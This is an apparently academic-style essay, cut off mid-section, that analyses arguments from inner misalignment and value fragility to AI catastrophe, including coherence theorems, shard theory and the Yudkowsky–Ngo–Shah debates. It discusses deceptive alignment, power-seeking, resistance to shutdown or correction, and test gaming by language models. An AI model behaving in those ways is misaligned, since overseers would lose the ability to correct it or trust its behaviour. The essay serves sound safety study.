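# Inner misalignment and value fragility: can the results of training AI be predicted, and how bad are small errors in its values?

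## The argument to be judged, and its terms

Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the measure that developers train an AI system to score well on and the goal that the trained system pursues. Value fragility is the claim that a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values would be worth little when judged by the right ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for value fragility in a 2009 essay. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

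Together, the two ideas support an argument that a sufficiently powerful AI system, built by methods like today's, would cause a catastrophe. The argument is that training gives the system goals that nobody chose, that these goals differ at least slightly from human values, and that a system powerful enough to reshape the world to fit those goals would leave little that people care about. Researchers disagree about almost every step, including whether such a system would have goals at all.

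### How training works

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It does this by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and a large network has billions of weights. They start out more or less random, and a training algorithm adjusts them, rather than a person setting them by hand.

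In each step of training a language model, the algorithm feeds the network a stretch of text and withholds the next word. The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A formula called the loss function turns those probabilities into a single number, which is high if the network gave the true next word a low probability. The algorithm then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower that number, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would. It then repeats the process with the next stretch of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months.

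In a second stage, called post-training, developers may train the network further on examples they have picked, or they may use reinforcement learning, which scores whole outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. At each stage, the training objective is the number that the algorithm trains the network to raise or lower.

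No one writes a goal into the network during this procedure. The training objective is part of the code that adjusts the weights, and that code stops running when training ends. The trained network is a set of weights that scored well in the situations that came up during training. If those weights make the system steer towards some outcome, that outcome is its learned goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the finished system's actions no longer depend on the training objective, so in a situation unlike any in training, its learned goal determines what it does. Bengio and colleagues accept the practical consequence, which is that developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave.

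### Outer and inner misalignment

Two gaps can therefore open between what developers want and what they get. Outer misalignment is a gap between the developers' intention and the training objective. Inner misalignment is a gap between the training objective and the learned goal. (The literature often calls the learned goal the "mesa-objective"; Hubinger explained in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that *mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*.)

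Suppose a company trains a household robot to keep a flat clean and scores it with a camera that measures visible dust. The robot learns to push the dust under the rug. This is outer misalignment, because the robot does what the score favours and the fault lies in the score. The company then corrects the score to count dust anywhere in the flat. The new robot cleans well throughout training, but it has learned to aim at the act of sweeping a dusty floor. In a home where it can scatter the dust it has collected, it does so and sweeps again. This robot, an example from Hubinger and colleagues, had the right training objective but acquired a different goal, which is called inner misalignment.

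Outer misalignment is the more familiar trouble. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers correct more often. Better scoring would help there. Inner misalignment can survive a perfect score, and the reason is visible in the two lines with which Hubinger and colleagues summarise training:

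$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the system's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions. $O_{\text{base}}$ is the training objective and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is the learned goal. The left-hand expression describes the training algorithm, which picks the weights whose policy scores best on the training objective. The right-hand expression describes the system, which picks the policy that scores best on its own goal, assuming for simplicity that it plans perfectly. Because $O_{\text{mesa}}$ does not appear in the left-hand expression, the learned goal affects the outcome of training only through the system's behaviour, and two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

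Their toy example is a maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors or, just as skilfully, to the red objects. Researchers have since produced such failures in trained agents and call them goal misgeneralisation.

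More varied mazes would separate doors from redness, but more data does not always help. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An observer could infer this from the delay. But a system that aims at button presses behaves exactly like one that aims at lamp light, so the training algorithm has no basis for selecting one over the other.

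The error can also appear without a change in surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans faithfully until it learns enough physics to know that the dirt still exists. They consider one case especially dangerous, which they call deceptive alignment. In this case, a system with a different goal has worked out what the training objective is and scores well on it as a means to its own ends. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of the system's actual goal.

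All these definitions apply only if the system has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term mesa-optimiser for a system that internally searches through possible plans or outputs and picks those that score high on some criterion represented inside it. A bottle cap is not a mesa-optimiser, because it does no searching itself, although a person optimised it to keep water in a bottle. They call the question of whether a trained network pursues a goal "non-trivial", and they concede in a footnote that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent goal. Here, "learned goal" means, more broadly, whatever a trained system in fact tends to bring about, whether or not it runs a search. This covers more systems, but some of them may have goals only in a weak sense.

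In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of posts by the researcher Steven Byrnes, inner alignment instead means agreement between a system's built-in reward function and its learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. Byrnes warns that most people who use the term mean the 2019 definition.

### The five premises

The argument from training to catastrophe can then be set out in five premises.

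1. The system pursues goals: describing it as steering towards some outcomes rather than others predicts its behaviour well, in new situations too.
2. Training does not settle which goals. Many different goals would have produced the behaviour that scored well.
3. The goals the system gets will differ from the ones its developers intended.
4. Strong optimisation for slightly wrong values destroys most of what people value.
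5. The system will have the power to optimise that strongly, and nothing will check it.

The best-known recent version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page on the book's companion site, summarises three of the book's chapters, and the summary closely matches premises 1, 3 and 4. Yudkowsky and Soares write that greater intelligence goes together with systems that pursue their own ends, that the preferences of these systems will be weird and at least slightly different from what any human asked for, and that those small differences are enough for the systems to prefer a world without people.

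Inner misalignment is the basis for premises 2 and 3, but premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. Even if a hundred goals fit the training data equally well, training might reliably produce the intended one because the method favours it. Premise 3 could also hold without inner misalignment, because a system that exactly adopts a faulty training objective has the wrong goal. In principle, a faulty objective and inner misalignment could cancel out, for example if raters rewarded flattery but the system learned to be honest anyway.

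Value fragility supplies premise 4, and someone can accept it without expecting inner misalignment, or the reverse. A person who accepts premises 2 and 3 expects inner misalignment, but may reject fragility because they think a system whose values differ from ours about as much as a neighbour's do would still build a decent world. Another person may agree that a slight error in values would ruin a strongly optimised future, but expect no such error because they believe that training on vast amounts of human writing instils the intended values well enough, or that developers can correct what it misses.

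Premises 3 and 4 are separate, but the argument works only if the errors that training produces are large enough to ruin the outcome. If even a tiny error would ruin it, a defender needs only the weak claim that the learned goal will be at least slightly off, which is hard to deny of any engineered thing. The defender has to show that training misses by a wide margin if only large errors are ruinous. Much of the dispute is about whether errors of the same kind and size can be both expected from training and bad enough to ruin the outcome.

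The error may also change between when developers measure it and when it matters. Developers can reduce it by trial and error in a system weak enough to test and retrain, but they cannot rely on this for a much stronger successor if nobody could recover from its first serious failure. So good behaviour in today's systems is evidence about premise 3 only if there is some reason to think that the methods that produced it will also work on stronger systems. The whole difficulty depends on premise 5, because people can repair a wrong goal while they can still switch the system off and retrain it.

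### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Two older theses form the background to the argument. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) put both into the form that most writers now use. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction and planning, is compatible in principle with almost any final goal. A system could therefore understand human morality thoroughly and still devote all its planning to counting grains of sand.

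The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals and gaining resources, because these aims help with so many different final goals. In an example from Byrnes's series, a system that aims to cure cancer expects to cure less of it if it is switched off or reprogrammed, so it has a reason to prevent both.

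The orthogonality thesis removes one objection to premise 3, that a sufficiently intelligent system would see for itself what is worth doing and do it. It does not support premise 3 itself, because it is about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not which ones training tends to produce. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it is easy to give a system any particular goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Orthogonality*, on their site, that it does not cover which goals are easy or hard to instil. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who defend the modest thesis about possibility and then reason as if intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated in practice, which would make hostile AI look far more likely than the modest thesis warrants.

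Instrumental convergence bears on premise 5 because a system with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to acquire power and resist correction. One exception Byrnes mentions is a system that aims to do what its human operator wants, which has a reason to shut down if the operator wants it to. He also thinks a slightly botched version of that aim could bring back the dangerous intermediate goals.

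### What "predictable" can mean

Predicting the results of training can mean predicting any of three things. In the case of the sweeping robot, someone might predict the divergence, which is that the robot will end up aiming at something other than a clean flat. Someone might predict the learned goal, which is to sweep dusty floors. Or someone might predict the outcome, a dirty flat, without having a view on why it happens.

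Yudkowsky and Soares claim to foresee that an AI's goal will diverge from the intended one, and what the outcome will be, but they deny that anyone can foresee the goal itself. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* they expect a powerful system to steer towards something weird that looks pointless to humans, with human extinction as a side effect. Their position seems incoherent at first, because someone who does not know what a system will aim at seems poorly placed to say that it will aim at the wrong thing, or what will follow.

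The part about divergence is easier to defend. A person can be sure that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which ticket will win. Similarly, if very many goals fit the training data and nothing favours the intended one, training will probably produce a different goal. The weak point is the assumption that nothing favours the intended goal. Every training method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, and a strong enough bias towards the intended goal would make that goal the likely result.

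Chess is the usual comparison for predicting the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky observes that he cannot guess the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and would make the same poor guesses for a lesser grandmaster. Yet he confidently expects a game between the two to end in one of the enormous number of positions in which Kasparov has won. He and Soares later made the same point about the chess program Stockfish in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* A person would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but any beginner playing against it can predict that they will lose.

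The chess comparison shows that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps towards it are not. But everybody knows the goal in chess, so the comparison does not show that an outcome can be predicted when the goal is unknown. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he can predict the result because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve. He also gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, provided that his friend wants him to catch the flight. If he did not know the driver's destination, he could not predict where they would end up, however skilled the driver was.

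Instrumental convergence fills the gap. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent system will do. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a goal they chose, it may have inherited its motives from a human template, as a detailed brain emulation might, or we can ask what would be useful for almost any goal. Someone who holds that learned goals are unpredictable has given up the first two, but can still use the third because it doesn't require knowing the particular goal. A beginner playing a grandmaster for money might be a better comparison than the ordinary chess game. He has no idea what she will spend the money on, but he can predict that he will lose it, since money is useful for nearly everything. In the argument about AI, the money corresponds to the land, energy and control over events that people depend on.

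Even so, losing the stakes is a catastrophe only if the system's use of them is also worth little to people, as premise 4 claims. The argument therefore makes a coarse prediction, that the future will be one of the very many possible worlds with little in them that people value. This prediction is only as secure as premises 4 and 5. It would be false if the system's odd goals included leaving people a generous share, or if others were able to stop the system, even though its goals would still have diverged from the intended ones as predicted.

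## Modelling the system as a utility maximiser

Premise 1 is that the system pursues goals. The strongest form of this premise is that the system is a utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value on one fixed scale. Such an agent has the same goal in every situation and has no reason to stop while any action would still raise the expected value. This makes it easy to reason about, and alarming if its goal is wrong. But a neural network is a large set of weights, so treating one as a utility maximiser needs justification.

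### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. If the agent isn't sure which outcome an option will lead to, it can calculate the option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose an agent gives an apple a utility of 10, a banana 6 and a cherry 0. A ticket with an even chance of an apple or a cherry has an expected utility of 5, so the agent would rather have the banana.

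In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this describes an agent's choices. They considered preferences between lotteries, such as the fruit ticket, and set four conditions:

- Completeness: between any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
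- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both L and M does not change which of them the agent prefers.

They proved that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when some utility function $u$ ranks lotteries as the agent does. If L gives each outcome $x_i$ the probability $p_i$, and M gives it the probability $q_i$, then

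$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)\ \ge\ \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

where the left-hand side means that the agent likes L at least as much as M. The agent's preferences settle the numbers completely, except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

The theorem shows that an agent's choices can be described briefly. There are infinitely many lotteries over three fruits, but three numbers are enough to work out every choice between them. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent stores those numbers or calculates with them. It also doesn't imply that the agent wants any particular thing, since $u$ can give any number to any outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the four conditions, so showing that a capable AI system would meet them takes a separate argument.

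### The money pump

Coherence arguments are meant to supply that separate argument. According to these arguments, an agent that breaks the conditions will accept needless losses, so an agent clever enough to avoid such losses must obey the conditions. The standard example is a money pump, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes as a sequence of actions that returns you to your starting point with less money.

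Suppose an agent prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry, and an apple to a banana, each strongly enough to pay 10p for the swap. It starts with an apple and £10. It pays a trader 10p to swap the apple for a cherry, another 10p to swap the cherry for a banana, and another 10p to swap the banana for the original apple. It now has the apple it started with and £9.70. After 33 rounds it has the apple and 10p.

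No utility function fits this agent. The cherry would need a higher number than the apple, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the apple a higher number than the banana, so the apple's number would have to be higher than itself.

The example is less decisive than it looks. An AI system with circular preferences about some obscure matter may never meet a trader who exploits them. The agent could also notice the pattern and refuse to trade. And it preferred what it got in each swap, even at the price, so it is not obvious that it should give up its preferences about fruit because they lose it money.

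### Why capable systems might look like maximisers

Yudkowsky's case depends less on traders than on what a training algorithm finds when it searches for a system that can solve hard problems. He defended it in a series of written conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosted in late 2021. The first was with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. The last was with the researcher Rohin Shah and appeared as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022).

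Yudkowsky thinks many hard problems have the same form, in which the solver has to search for an action that leads, through some chain of consequences, to a result that scores well. In a conversation with Ngo, he compared this to driving. A training algorithm that produces a system good at driving red cars also produces one that could drive blue cars, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. He thinks that designing a machine, running a laboratory and outwitting people have more in common than most researchers realise, so a system trained until it is very good at one will be close to being good at the others.

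This claim is as much about plans as about the systems that make them. Soares gave the example of getting a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. The reasoning that leads to a way around the fog also leads to preventing people from filling the room with fog. The plan can include that step even if nobody gave the planner a dislike of people or a utility function.

An incoherent plan wastes effort because its parts work against each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, ending up with one fewer than it started with. A training algorithm that rewards having apples will weed out this habit. If it weeds out enough such habits, the trained network will imperfectly resemble a utility maximiser, even though no part of it enforces consistency.

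When Shah asked for a concrete story of how this goes wrong, Yudkowsky suggested a scaled-up version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games by planning ahead. In this story, its developers train it on video games, computer puzzles, robot tasks and a vast amount of text. At some point it learns that people affect how well it does on its tasks, and it starts making plans that influence them. Yudkowsky saw this as the same skill a game-playing system uses to account for enemies when planning a level of Super Mario. Shah thought this would happen eventually, but perhaps not so quickly.

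Yudkowsky's claim is about what developers will get first using methods like today's, not about every possible intelligent system. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

### Ngo's alternatives

Ngo thought that a system might understand the world much better than people do while being much less of an agent. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks while seeming to pursue few goals, if any. In a later write-up, he began by observing that AI systems of very limited generality had already solved several of the field's "grand challenges". Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 worked by combining a huge number of shallow memorised patterns, and doubted that making it larger would be enough to reach general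 intelligence. Developers have since made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which brings the training of language models closer to the kind Yudkowsky's argument is about.

Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that a system could plausibly become superhuman at proving formal theorems without becoming an agent in any worrying sense, but he objected that nobody could save the world with it. He believes that once one developer can build a dangerously powerful system, others will follow within a few months or years, so somebody must first use AI to do something drastic enough to stop them, which he calls a pivotal act. Most of his answers to Ngo rely on the need for such an act.

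In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shah summarises Ngo's proposals, with corrections by both men. One proposal was to use limited systems to do better alignment research. Ngo hoped they could help before any system had the deeper problem-solving skills that lead to taking over. Yudkowsky replied that this work is itself lethally dangerous, and that no system could do it and still be weak enough to be safe.

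Ngo also suggested systems that state a plan and leave people to decide whether to carry it out. Yudkowsky answered that this is no significant improvement if the plan is powerful enough to matter. His example is a plan for microscopic machinery, with megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check. He thinks a plan modest enough for people to check will not achieve enough. Shah was more hopeful. He argued that such a plan could cause a disaster only if it were complicated enough that the people carrying it out did not see where it led, so leaving the decision to people would at least raise the level of intelligence at which the danger begins. He thought there was a real chance that this would be enough.

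A third idea was to constrain the reasoning of a system that plans ahead. Yudkowsky's view of this is closer to Ngo's than his tone suggests. He thinks a workable solution is unlikely, but he expects the first one, if there is one, to consist almost entirely of keeping the system from thinking about dangerous topics that it does not need. But according to Shah's summary of his view, such constraints tend to make the system worse at planning, and the first very capable systems will probably not have them.

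Finally, a system might aim mainly at plans with certain properties, such as deferring to its user, rather than at outcomes in the world. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky answered that such a system is possible but hard to build, for the same reason. When Shah asked what would happen to a system trained to behave well only in safe situations, Yudkowsky said that he would "expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail", where corrigibility means accepting correction. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. He reversed the car comparison to argue that training a system only in safe situations does not guarantee that its good behaviour will disappear elsewhere, just as training a robot only on blue cars does not guarantee that it will drive red ones badly.

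If a pivotal act isn't required, the case against Ngo's proposals is weaker, though it doesn't fail entirely. Ngo expected the first such systems to create great wealth and many scientific advances, in a world that would by then take the danger more seriously. Someone who thinks many modest contributions could add up to safety can accept most of what Yudkowsky says about planning and still want to build what Ngo describes.

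### Shah's objection: any behaviour maximises something

Shah had earlier raised a more basic difficulty with coherence arguments. Take any agent at all, and let its policy be the rule that gives its action $a$ after each possible history $h$ of what it has seen and done. Then define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

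The agent gets the highest possible score at every step, so it perfectly maximises $U$. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. So knowing only that a system maximises some utility function doesn't help us predict what it will do.

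The trick works because $U$ is defined over whole histories, including the agent's own actions. Even the agent that paid for its own apple counts as maximising utility if it values having made exactly those trades in that order.

The objection also weakens the argument about small errors. A utility function over histories could be slightly wrong because it assigns maximum utility to one history in which, in Shah's example, he needlessly stubs his toe, and that error would hardly be catastrophic. Errors become dangerous when a system has a fairly simple goal about the world that is wrong about something important, and the theorem gives no reason to expect such a goal.

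One response is to ask whether a utility function gives a shorter description of the system's behaviour. A reply to Shah, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, compares the lengths of computer programs that predict a twitching robot. A utility function that predicts the robot has to include every twitch, so using one doesn't make the program shorter. For a good chess program, though, "it is trying to win" is a short description that predicts a great deal. Under this test, premise 1 could turn out to be false, which it could not if it only claimed that a utility function exists.

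Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, offers a different reply. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence pushes systems towards being goal-directed even if it does not logically require this. A system whose preferences conflict has a reason to resolve the conflict. But AI Impacts, the research group that published her reply, notes that this pressure may be weak and that it acts only on systems that have preferences.

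Coherence also constrains behaviour once one limits what the preferences can be about. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates this with a program that stores Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. If the program has stored 5, 8 and then 14, an observer can tell that at least one entry is wrong without knowing which. Similarly, if an agent cares only about where it ends up, and it pays to move from one place to another and then pays to move back, it has wasted its money no matter where it wants to end up.

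Yudkowsky replies that reinforcement learning scores a system on later results, so strategies that run in circles score badly, and a system that loved going in circles for its own sake would not survive training. This seems right about training of that kind, but it concedes Shah's point about the theorem, because the argument now rests on how people train AI. Shah does expect developers to build systems that plan by reasoning about consequences, and in his exchange with Yudkowsky he said he was in "violent agreement" that such reasoning is a major source of danger. But he thinks there is a reasonable chance that the reasoning will serve an acceptable goal without much extra effort. He also expects planning ability to grow gradually out of simpler habits, and he takes Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change.

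### Thornley's objection: preferences can have gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either act like a utility maximiser or follow strategies that are worse for it than some available alternative. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that agents who meet their theorem's conditions have a utility function, but not that agents who violate those conditions must follow such strategies.

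He concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a violin and a painting. If it were exactly indifferent, adding £5 to the violin would make it prefer the violin, but it still has no preference. It does prefer the violin with £5 to the violin alone. A trader might seem able to exploit this. The agent starts with the violin and £5, trades both for the painting, and then trades the painting for the violin alone. It objects to neither trade but ends up £5 worse off.

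Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It may still take the painting, but it will then refuse the violin alone, because it has already turned down the same violin with £5. The trader gets nothing, and the agent's preferences still have a gap, so no utility function represents them.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the theorems exist and are relevant, and that a critic needs stronger arguments against completeness. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since some people use "coherence theorem" for any result showing that an agent must have a certain kind of consistency to avoid a certain kind of foolishness, and such results do exist. But if the rule protects the agent as Thornley claims, it can avoid sure losses without ranking every option against every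 other.

Gaps in an agent's preferences could be useful. An agent with no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late would have less reason to give anything up to get either. But the objection does not show that training will produce such an agent, and an agent with these gaps could still pursue something terrible where it does have definite preferences.

### What would justify the model

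In their second conversation and the public discussion that followed, Ngo questioned how far Yudkowsky could trust very general abstractions about intelligence when applying them to real systems. He compared being told that something follows from Yudkowsky's theory to being told by the financier George Soros that something follows from his theory of reflexivity. An outsider cannot tell whether the idea is precise enough to predict anything, Ngo argued, so he asked for successful predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong test, since nobody expects calculus to predict a planet. He said the proper question is how we know that a particular thing in the world is close to the abstraction.

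Anyone using the maximiser model to predict a catastrophe should first look for evidence that the AI system's goals stay the same across contexts, concern outcomes in the world, and reach far into the future. A system's goals could have any one of these features without the others.

The most direct attempt to look for a utility function in language models is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, repeatedly showed models two at a time, and made them choose. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, so that the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

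$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ turns the gap between the two averages, relative to the spread, into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit was better for more capable models. Circular preferences, like those of the agent with the fruit, became rarer with scale and made up less than 1% of cases in the largest models. Some fitted values were disturbing. For example, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

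Shah's trick does not account for this result. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and arbitrary answers to that many questions would almost certainly not fit one scale. But Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders in which they could present a pair, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent, when it may have no view. The models also had to choose one option, even where a person would call the two equal. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that language models' answers to survey questions about cultural values changed with small changes in presentation, so it is risky to infer a fixed set of values from answers in one format.

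On theoretical grounds, *Contra "Strong Coherence"* also questions whether a single utility function would govern a system in all contexts. It draws on the idea that values are influences on decisions, strengthened by past rewards and triggered by particular situations. Someone who loves dogs, for example, can make sensible plans to have more of them without judging every choice by its effect on the number of dogs. If a language model's apparent goals depend on which persona it is portraying, or if most of its errors are random, a utility function fitted in one setting may predict its behaviour poorly in another.

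Even perfectly stable answers would not show whether the system tries to bring anything about. A network trained on human writing could learn which outcomes people describe as better or worse, and rank them consistently when asked, without pursuing any of them. To show that the ranking is a goal, a researcher would have to show that it guides what the system does when it can act, including when following it requires giving something up or when nobody has asked about it.

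Ngo gave a reason to think that a system's goals might not reach far into the future. He imagined a system trained to run scientific experiments lasting hours or days. It would be very good at them but would lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because training had never rewarded it for working that long. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Transformer-XL, an early language model. As he recalled, its developers trained it on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and found that it could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a factor of ten and would have been a little surprised by a factor of a hundred. But a system could handle longer text without caring about later events, so neither factor shows how far ahead its goals would reach. A system that cares only about the next hour has little reason to build a factory that takes a year to complete,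 however well it maximises.

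## Other models of what the system is

Someone who doubts that training produces a utility maximiser still needs a way to predict what a trained system will do. Researchers have proposed treating it as a bundle of drives that different situations trigger, as a predictor that portrays characters, or as something whose failures mostly serve no aim. These models lead to different expectations about the system's goals in new situations, so the choice between them affects the rest of the argument.

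### A bundle of drives

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022 as an account of human values. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions, built up by past rewards and activated by certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person whose brain registers a reward when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has something like a friendship shard, which affects what they do around friends but hardly affects how they fill in a tax return.

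Turner's argument that "reward is not the optimization target" extends the theory to AI. It starts from what reward does in the training code. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin, each press makes the training algorithm adjust the network's weights to make what the robot just did more likely. The network was mostly processing litter and bins at the time, so the adjustment strengthens the computations for recognising litter, moving towards it and carrying it to a bin. It doesn't strengthen a desire for reward, because no such desire contributed to what the robot did.

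Suppose the robot learns that the button exists and what it does, and could press it itself. The computations that choose its actions are about litter, and pressing the button would leave the litter on the ground. It would also strengthen the robot's tendency to press the button, so the robot would collect less litter in future. Turner concludes that a robot able to foresee this would leave the button alone, much as a person who cares about their family has a reason to refuse a drug they would come to want more than anything else.

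Textbooks prove that certain reinforcement learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner replies to this obvious objection that real training does not meet the conditions of the proofs. In one such algorithm, the agent estimates the value of every possible situation. A large reward raises the estimates for the situations that lead to it, then for the ones that lead to those, until the agent heads for the reward from wherever it starts. Turner argues that if real training worked this way, anybody who learned by reward would end up crossing the world to take cocaine. Some of the proofs also require the agent to try every action at least once, and a robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

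Training selects for whatever goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for wanting reward, as in the maze with the red doors. So the fact that training selects systems that get a lot of reward doesn't show that those systems want reward.

Turner's argument concerns methods that directly adjust how likely a network is to take each action. Critics have pointed to systems such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which plan by searching for the moves with the best predicted result. The argument is weaker for these systems because they use predictions of reward to help choose their moves.

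Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. In 2022 he reasoned that a system early in training would have no knowledge of reward, so the algorithm could not strengthen thoughts about it. That may be true of a robot that starts with random weights, but a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning, without some special push, will not produce a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. He doesn't count it as a counterexample when a language model writes the expected answers into a program to pass its tests, since the model may be aiming to pass the tests rather than to increase its reward. The behaviour is consistent with both motives, and researchers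 have no reliable way to tell them apart.

If Turner is right, a system usually learns to pursue something that accompanied reward in training. He finds this encouraging because developers can concentrate on which computations they strengthen, and need not find a training objective that would be safe to maximise. But it also makes inner misalignment possible, since the learned goal can differ from the training objective.

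Shard theory predicts that the system's behaviour in a new situation depends on which drives the situation triggers. The litter robot might clean a beach because it resembles a park, yet ignore a crisp packet on a kitchen floor. Human psychology offers some support for this picture. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Shard Theory* suggests that bargaining between shards could explain why people act against their own better judgement. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with research on how people learn, and found that its emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the situations in which people acquired them. For example, someone who decides on reflection that honesty matters may be honest in a situation where nobody has ever rewarded honesty. It would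 be evidence against shard theory if an AI system steadily pursued one outcome across settings that had none of the cues present when it earned reward.

A system that starts as a bundle of drives may come to act like a utility maximiser. If its kitchen drives keep undoing the work of its garden drives, both are satisfied less than they would be under some fixed compromise. If that compromise sets a rate of exchange, so that one clean kitchen is always worth two tidy flower beds, the system makes its choices on a single scale, as a utility maximiser does. A system that can think about its own drives could work out such a compromise deliberately, and training that penalises wasted effort would also push the system towards one.

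Turner's own argument gives this reply some support. His robot refuses to press the button because it foresees that its later self would care less about litter. The robot is protecting its present goals, one of the intermediate aims that Bostrom expects almost any intelligent agent to have. But the drives are not guaranteed to settle on one scale. People reflect a great deal and still want different things at work and at home. Even if the drives did settle, the scale could give weight to many things, possibly including some that people care about, so the result might be less alien than a maximiser with one odd goal.

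### A predictor that portrays characters

The litter robot has no drives until reward creates them. A language model, by contrast, has already learned to continue an enormous amount of text written by and about people before its reinforcement learning begins. To continue a story well, it has to keep track of what each character knows and wants.

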